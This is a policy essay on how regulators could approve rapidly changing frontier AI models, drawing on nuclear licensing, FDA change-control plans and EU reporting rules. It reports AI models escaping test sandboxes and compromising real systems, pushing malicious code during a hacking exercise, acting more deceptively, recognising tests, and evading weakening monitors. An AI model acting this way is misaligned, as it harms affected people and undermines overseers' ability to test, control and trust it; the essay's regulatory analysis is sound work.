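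The FAA can set a numerical limit on risk when it licenses commercial space launches, because engineers can estimate where the pieces of a rocket will fall. The expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and explosions must not exceed 0.0001. Engineers have no similar way to estimate how many people will try to get an AI model's help with a weapon, or how inventive those people will be.

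A regulator could apply the nuclear approach to misuse by having the government define the attacker, for example as someone with a biology degree, a month to spare, ten paid accounts and no access to the weights. The developer would then have to show that a skilled team with the same resources could not get dangerous help from the model. This test would replace an unreliable probability estimate, and outsiders could repeat it.

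Much would depend on which attacker the government described. If that attacker were too weak, a model could pass and still be easy to misuse, and a new trick shared online could make last year's description obsolete. A nuclear site can also rely on physical barriers and vetted staff, whereas an AI service has to answer requests from strangers.

The standards for theft and misuse would also have to match. A misuse test that assumes attackers cannot reach the weights is good evidence only while the data centre keeps them out. If someone stole the weights, the developer's filters and account checks would no longer protect anyone, and withdrawing the deployment card would not recover the stolen copy.

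## The frontier models of 2026: approval when the system keeps changing

Anthropic, an American AI company, released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November. Britain's nuclear regulators now aim to assess a reactor design in two years, almost five times as long. A two-year review of Fable 5 that began on its release date would end in June 2028.

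### The release record

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5 and 10 weeks before Fable 5.2, so the gap between versions is shorter than five months. At that rate, Anthropic would release nine more versions during a two-year review.

Google DeepMind was faster still. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The four did not simply replace one another. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users at first, while Neon did about as well as the best rival coding agents at half the cost per task.

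| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Publishes its safety report on Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
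| November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Releases Gemini 4 Neon |

These dates show how often companies release models when they don't have to wait for a regulator's approval. A compulsory review would slow releases, which some of its supporters would welcome. But ONR's two-year target depends on a stable design, and an AI developer that kept improving its model during the review could not offer one.

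A late approval would still have some value because companies keep older models in service, but most customers would already have moved to a better one.

### One model sold as two products

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it.

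Approving only the weights would cover both products but leave untested the safeguards that made a public release possible. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months before June, Anthropic had considered this class of model too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

Approving the complete product would mean approving two products, and Fable itself relies on other models. When its filters flag a request, Fable often passes it to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable's design reference would therefore have to include both models, and retiring either would change the approved product. Businesses that connect through the API have to configure this fallback themselves. Anthropic also keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but some customers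 can use Fable without this retention until a new monitoring system is ready. Two customers of Fable 5.2 may therefore be using products with different safeguards.

The safeguards also change between versions. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5, shows that within two days of the release the company had replaced its original safeguard on using the model to develop other frontier models with one that passes such requests to an Opus model. Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following what Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* describes as a US export-control directive. After restoring access, it adjusted the biology filters to block fewer harmless requests.

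A regulator could handle Fable and Mythos with one shared safety case and a separate supplement for each. Tests of how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it would apply to both. Fable would also need evidence that its filters stop attackers. Mythos would be approved for a narrower range of conditions (a narrower "envelope" in nuclear terms) and would need evidence that Anthropic vets its users properly.

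Even the shared part has to refer to an exact version. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and based them on an early snapshot. Using an early snapshot may have made little difference, but a regulator as strict as ONR about matching evidence to the design would have asked what Anthropic changed in those seven weeks and whether METR's conclusions still held.

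### How much behaviour changes between versions

Two versions of Claude Mythos released five months apart behaved very differently in one of Anthropic's tests. The company placed the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

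The behaviour improved, so a regulator relying on the old result would have been too strict. If the behaviour had worsened by the same factor, the regulator would have approved a dangerous model because its predecessor was safe. The regulator could not have predicted from the version numbers which change to expect.

Anthropic weakened the test's sandbox on purpose, so the percentages measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, not how often ordinary work provides one. They also cover only one kind of misbehaviour. Opus 5.5's 3.3% is too close to the other model's 3.1% to show that either behaves better.

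Other changes have been mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it had judged false. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model handled requests about biological weapons in long conversations better than its predecessor, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. A regulator that kept a single overall score would miss these changes, because some of them cancel out.

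The reason for an improvement also matters. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the newer models' ability to tell that they were being tested.

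### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the text of a test can contain clues that it is a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not act differently.

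*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. An automated investigator looked at the model's internal activity in each transcript of an audit, and a second AI model scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

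Evaluators could try comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, but they would have very few of the second kind. If the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 would be without suspicion. If it misbehaved in 3% of those 40, evaluators would expect to see the misbehavior about once. Those runs might also differ from the rest in some other way.

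A bad result is still informative even if the model suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. However, approval depends on good results, and test awareness weakens good results as evidence more than it weakens bad ones.

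A regulator could rely more on records of how a model behaves in real work. Developers already use other AI models to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Harm before release

Unlike a reactor on paper, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

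In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that its monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools, and estimates that expanded monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

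OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

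Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, one of them in January with an early version of Opus 4.6. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case because it left out some tests that had also been online. After finding that case, the company searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

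A review that began at release would have come too late for most of these incidents. It might also have caused one, since the July exercise with Mythos 5 was the British government's own test. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber testing. ONR's inspectors mostly work from documents and test results, but an AI regulator that runs dangerous models would need containment as good as the developer's.

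### Approving only major versions

The simplest way to keep up with new releases would be to review Fable 5 and approve 5.1 and 5.2 without separate reviews, but the developer could easily abuse this because it chooses the version numbers.

A small change in version number can also accompany a large change in capability. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming ability, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. On a simulated robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. METR judged the new model "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

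OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A regulator that reviewed GPT-6 and then waited for GPT-7 would have allowed GPT-6.1 without reviewing it.

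A better trigger would be the effect of a change, as it is for reactors, and companies already use capability thresholds in this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity.

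Thresholds are less useful for behaviour. Mythos 5.2, for instance, behaved quite differently from Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox, though it did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons. Somebody also has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on biology but wanted to know what result would have changed it. He disagreed with its decision on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had estimated a speed-up of roughly 1.9 times, possibly as much as three, and one of the signs Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling.

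### Reusing earlier evidence

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 shows how a developer can build on its earlier assessments. Anthropic compared the model with Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons and found only modest differences. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, so Anthropic concluded that it also fell below that threshold and applied the same biological safeguards as it had to Fable 5.1. For misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic carried over the overall rating of "low" from its August risk report.

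Reusing evidence from an older model is reasonable where the two models have similar abilities and fail in similar ways. ONR also wants to reuse more of its judgements, and its planned framework for reactors should make it easier to carry them from one stage to the next. But abilities change more predictably than behaviour. If an older model couldn't design a weapon, and the new one makes the same mistakes, the new one probably can't either. If the older model stayed inside its sandbox, that is weaker evidence that the new one will, because a different round of training can change such behaviour a lot.

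Evaluators can also run out of hard enough tests. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't set one and concluded that it needed more hard tasks. By September, METR was basing its review of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days of access for its own tests. A reviewer in that position reuses the developer's evidence as well as its own.

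Mowshowitz worries that a series of modest improvements will eventually hide a sudden jump in ability to help make weapons, and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. Comparing each model with the last fully reviewed version, as well as its predecessor, would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the tests might miss the jump.

### Safety cases that change with the model

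A regulator could also ask the developer to keep a safety case up to date, and check the parts that each new model affects. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of later training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power was hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

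Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is already arranged somewhat like a nuclear safety case. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims, and covers an unreleased model as well as Mythos 5. The structure is useful because a new model does not affect every claim equally. A regulator might sort some of them like this:

| Claim in the report | What a new model would require |
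|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | New tests, because abilities usually grow |
| Experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | A check that the new model's training was similar |
| The alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | A new assessment, with allowance for test awareness |
| Safeguards would probably limit harm from the company's own use | Evidence that the existing monitors can catch the new model |
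| The report has considered the right threats | A review if the model can do something new |

Most items in the table need new work. The company's internal safeguards are the most likely to last, because they aren't tied to a particular model.

Keeping the document current also creates a lot of reading. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and the next card is more than 200. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of that next card, mainly covers what had changed because the cards now appear so often. A regulator could also focus on changes if the developer marked them all, but it would be trusting the developer to know which older claims the new model had undermined.

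A fixed timetable would be a poor substitute. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them when certain changes increase risk. Under a six-month schedule alone, a June report on Fable 5 could have gone unrevised until December, after 5.1 and 5.2 had come out.

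### The case for licensing the developer

The incidents of 2026 are the best argument for regulating companies, because they came from configuration errors, gaps in monitoring and mistakes in building tests, none of which a regulator would find by questioning a finished model. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases. A licence could require a company to check its contractors' work, keep searchable records and prove that its containment works before a training run starts.

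Much of this is familiar to the companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to test models during training, before release, and after release, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before protections are ready. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on nuclear and aviation practice, recommends doing risk work before the final training run, when that work is least burdensome.

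A licence could also contain hold points. OpenAI runs its own version, which it described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release:

| Stage | What OpenAI does | What a legal hold point could add |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Trains without live internet access, monitors all activity by its most capable models, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | An inspector confirms that these controls work before training starts |
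| Use by employees | Tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | The company needs permission before giving the model real access |
| Public release | Runs more safety tests, examines alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models | The regulator checks that the version for release is the one that passed |

OpenAI's emergency stop also works by default, because the company's most capable research models cannot produce output if the control system becomes unavailable.

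If a regulator placed hold points where risk changes significantly, which is ONR's test, the middle stage might matter most, because employees can then use the model with access to the internet and the company's systems. The public release gets most of the attention but comes later.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop at its own hold point, even with a release planned for the following month. OpenAI says its demand for stronger evidence is slowing releases. The company had a successor on the market by November, so the delay was short, but it still put OpenAI at some disadvantage because Google was releasing a model every couple of weeks.

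### Objections to licensing the developer

OpenAI was also free to decide otherwise, because its leaders may accept or reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic likewise revised its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons shortly before applying them in its August report. The new thresholds may be better, but a nuclear operator cannot rewrite its own licence conditions.

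Licensing doesn't remove the need to judge models, either. OpenAI had reviews, monitors and a large safety staff, and still produced a model that it considered unfit to release. Someone has to examine each model at the hold point, using tests that the model may recognise. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1. If a regulator took that long at each of three hold points, the reviews would take up six of the 11 weeks between Fable versions on average. METR examined only the model's ability to do AI research. A regulator would also have to cover weapons, hacking and misbehaviour, so it would need either more people or fewer releases.

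Close supervision can make supervisors dependent on the company they supervise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, that places Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. It lets outsiders see things about the developer that no test through an API could show. But OpenAI chose the assessors, which puts them under much the same pressure as evaluators that a developer hires. A regulator with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position.

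Companies also argue that caution puts them at a disadvantage unless their rivals have to be cautious too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further, but it has not settled where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass. A licensing law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction at the same time, but not those in other countries.

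Withdrawing a licence would be a drastic penalty, because it could cut off all of the company's customers at once. Anthropic suspended its newest model, Fable 5, in June, three days after launch, and later restored it, which suggests that a narrower penalty is feasible. A regulator able to stop a single model or training run would be more likely to use its powers than one that could only close the whole business.

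## AI medical devices in the United States: approving changes in advance

The maker of an AI medical device in the United States can get some future changes approved along with the device. The FDA reviews these changes in a document called a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later retrain the software and release the new version without another application. The rules for the Vogtle reactors also sorted changes in advance, mostly by where the affected detail appeared in a document. An FDA plan goes further by setting the tests that a new version must pass.

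### The law and the guidance

Congress provided the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get a faulty device onto the market by promising to fix it later. By contrast, a resolution plan for a GDA issue commits a reactor vendor to work that the design still needs.

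The same section limits gradual drift. Makers can get many types of device cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one the FDA has already authorised. A version changed under a plan can't be used for this comparison until the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA's latest final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is a reissue of its December 2024 guidance of the same title. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Other countries may also start to allow such plans. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to do so.

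### What goes into a plan

The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it will update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but suggests that the maker set boundaries for those updates.

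The next part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance. It should keep the test data separate from the training data and generally take the two from different hospitals. The FDA also asks how the maker will tell users about an update, watch for problems afterwards and, where possible, go back to the previous version.

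The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

A significant change needs fresh review if it isn't in the plan, or if the maker departs from the protocol when making it. A planned change must also keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
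|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting emergencies | A claim that it can predict an emergency before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more phones and tablets with suitable cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker tests it against a different reference standard |
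| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator example, the maker made the planned change and altered only the standard for judging the result, but the FDA would still want to review it. In the patient monitor example, the maker retrained the model as planned and found that it had gained an ability nobody had asked for.

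A maker that releases such a change without review breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. The maker also usually needs a new review to change the plan.

### Fibresolve, from first authorisation to second version

Fibresolve is a program that examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. Its result is either "suggestive" of the disease or "inconclusive". Its maker, Imvaria, applied to the FDA in June 2022 and received authorisation in 2024.

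FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Fibresolve caught 41% of those 83, while a panel of five specialists working without biopsy results caught 13%. But the program wrongly flagged 13% of the other patients, compared with 4% for the panel.

The FDA disagreed with Imvaria's targets, both of which favoured the company's program, Fibresolve. Imvaria had compared the program's detection rate with the cautious panel's but had measured its false alarms against a fixed and easier target. The FDA still found a "small probable benefit", partly because the disease is hard to diagnose. It required doctors to use the result only as part of a wider discussion among specialists. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so it also ordered a further study with modern ones.

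Imvaria applied for a change plan on 30 June 2025, and the FDA cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November. The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2025) allow Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data and add inputs such as age, as long as it still uses the scan. Each new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning it may not be worse by more than a set margin, which the public summary doesn't give.

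The figures appeared in July 2026 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which describes version 2. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's records show that it came later. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of those is missing, the program uses version 1.

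| Measure | Limit for a new version | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | Above 30%, and not 10 points worse than version 1 | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Patients without the disease whom it did not flag | Above 80%, and not 10 points worse than version 1 | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

Version 2 passed, but the improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Only 137 of the patients had scans of the kind the label allows. Among them, version 2 caught one more patient and raised two fewer false alarms.

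The test was also easier than a new study would have been. Imvaria used the same 300 patients for both versions, which makes the comparison precise. But a company that keeps reusing one set of patients may eventually pick a version that happens to work well on those patients. The scans were no newer than before, so the result doesn't resolve the FDA's doubts about modern scans.

A margin of ten points is wide for a program that catches only 41% of patients. According to the FDA's summary, Imvaria compares each version with the prior one, so small declines could add up, although the fixed minimums of 30% and 80% limit how far performance could fall. The FDA's patient monitor example is safer because the maker compares every new version with the original device.

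### How many devices have a plan

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most of the recent ones seem to lack a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The figure also doesn't show how many companies have used their plans, because a company can hold one for years without changing its device.

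Public information about the devices is incomplete. Only 77 of the 168 summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a device was tested on people like those who will use it. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the performance a planned change must achieve, but the numbers for Fibresolve came from a paper that the company helped write. An AI regulator should publish the required performance when it approves a plan, so that outsiders can check later results against it.

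### Which AI changes could qualify

Fibresolve suits this method unusually well because it has one stated use, doctors eventually learn whether each answer was right, and Imvaria knew what kinds of change it wanted to make. The FDA even allowed a new architecture, which most AI developers would call a new model. The amount of change inside a model therefore matters less than whether the tests cover what the product can do, and covering that is much easier when a program has only two possible answers.

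A misuse filter is the part of a frontier AI product that comes closest to this. Suppose the online shop's assistant from the earlier example has an approved filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000. The plan lets the developer retrain the filter whenever a new attack is discovered, provided the new version misses no more than 60 of 50,000 dangerous test requests that the developer has never seen. A filter as good as the old one would miss about 50 and would pass roughly 93% of the time. The plan would also need to limit how many harmless requests the filter may block, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

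With such a plan, the developer could release the repair as soon as it passed, but the regulator would have to limit the number of attempts. A filter that was 40% more likely to miss a request would have about a 13% chance of passing. If the developer tried ten such filters with independent results, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one would pass. The regulator would also have to keep adding new attacks to the test because, unlike lung diseases, people who want to misuse a model change their methods.

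Other changes would fit less well:

| Proposed change | Approve in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a misuse filter | Yes | It has one job, and testers can count both kinds of mistake |
| Put a new model inside a program that sorts invoices into fixed categories | Probably | The program can return only a category, which staff can check |
| Add Spanish to a shop assistant | Probably | The tasks stay the same, and testers can repeat the tests in Spanish |
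| Put a new model inside a shop assistant that writes freely | Usually not | Customers could use abilities that the old model lacked |
| Train a general-purpose model further | Only within strict limits | Training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Release a new base model for general use | No | The developer learns much of what it can do only after training |

General-purpose models don't meet the first condition, a stated use, because people use them for almost anything. They also gain abilities that nobody planned, as the patient monitor did. The FDA requires a new submission for the monitor because its maker wants to advertise the ability. Doctors have little reason to rely on a function the maker doesn't advertise, but chatbot users will find and use unadvertised abilities. An AI regulator would therefore have to require a new review whenever tests revealed a significant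 new ability, whether or not the developer advertised it.

The regulator could use the plan to let a developer train an approved model further if its scores on hacking and biology tests stayed below set levels and it behaved no worse than the approved version. That could cover a short round of training to correct a recurring mistake. These conditions would offer little protection against abilities that nobody had thought to test, and a model that could detect that it was being tested might behave better in tests than elsewhere. Much more capable versions would often exceed the limits and need a full review anyway.

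Choosing the margin for frontier AI would be harder than it was for Fibresolve. Doctors can tolerate some loss of accuracy because they consider other evidence before treating a patient, but nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers. If the possible harm is help with a weapon, even an increase in risk too small to measure might be unacceptable.

### Generative AI in medicine

The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for advice. It received more than 500 comments, many of them contradictory, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI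 Medical Device Framework*, 2026). An AI regulator could use the same two criteria to decide which products may have a change plan.

Free-text answers are also hard to mark. A company can use a second AI model as a judge, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges. If the judge tends to miss the same things as the model it is marking, a new version could pass despite its mistakes. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever a company relies on an AI judge to select an update. This would be safer, but it would use up some of the time a change plan is meant to save.

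*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, treats change plans as the main route to approving agents that keep changing after release. That seems optimistic for agents that choose their own changes, because their makers couldn't give the FDA a short list of specific changes.

Even for a simple product, the regulator won't see each new version before customers do, so it relies on the company to test honestly and hold back any version that fails. When a maker submits a change plan with an application to approve a high-risk device, the FDA must refuse the plan if the maker's methods or facilities don't meet the agency's quality rules. An AI regulator could likewise offer change plans only to developers whose testing and records it had inspected. It could carry out these inspections as part of licensing.

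## The European Union and California: new safety reports for changed models

In the European Union and California, a developer can release a frontier model without a regulator's permission, but it has to report on the model's safety around the time of release and again if it later changes the model significantly. The FDA's change plans let device makers skip a review for certain changes. The European and Californian rules don't require such a review, so the important question is which changes require a new report.

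### The Act and the Code

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It applies to any company, or "provider", that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects them to estimate whether it will before pretraining starts.

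The Act leaves most of the practical detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

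### What a Model Report contains

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and humans losing control of the model.

| Part of the report | What the developer supplies |
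|---|---|
| The model | How it trained the model, how it expects people to use it, how the versions differ, and the system instructions |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed, and what would invalidate the argument |
| Evidence | The results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each |
| Safeguards | The protections against misuse and theft |
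| Outside views | Any available reports by independent evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part |
| Plans | How it intends to develop the model over the next six months |

The reasons for proceeding are the closest thing in the report to a nuclear safety case. A developer might argue that its model is safe to sell because no known attack gets past its biology filter. It would have to add that the argument fails if somebody finds such an attack, and update the report if that happens. A reactor vendor records its assumptions about the operator for much the same reason.

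The five random samples let the AI Office see what a score is based on, but they would probably miss an uncommon fault. If 1% of a test's transcripts contain a fault, five samples have about a 5% chance of including one of them. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance, and the Code allows it to ask for more than five.

The Code normally counts all versions of a model together, including those with few or no safeguards. Anthropic could therefore describe Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in one report if it explained how their safeguards differ. The Code applies to models, not finished products, but developers must also consider the software and tools that customers are likely to add.

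### When the report is due

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. At the pace of Google's releases in the autumn of 2026, the full report on one model could arrive after the next model was on the market.

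After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools and new kinds of use, so a change can require an update even if the weights stay the same. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involves a similar model from another company. When OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July 2026, its rivals may therefore have had to reconsider their reports.

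If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month.

The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run begins as work on the same model. If Anthropic built Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from one pretraining run, it could update a single report instead of writing three. A material change requires an update whether or not the developer gives the model a new version number.

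### Less evidence for a similar model

A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on manipulation but not on cyberattacks. To qualify, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk.
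- The developer knows of no other difference that is likely to make the model materially more dangerous.

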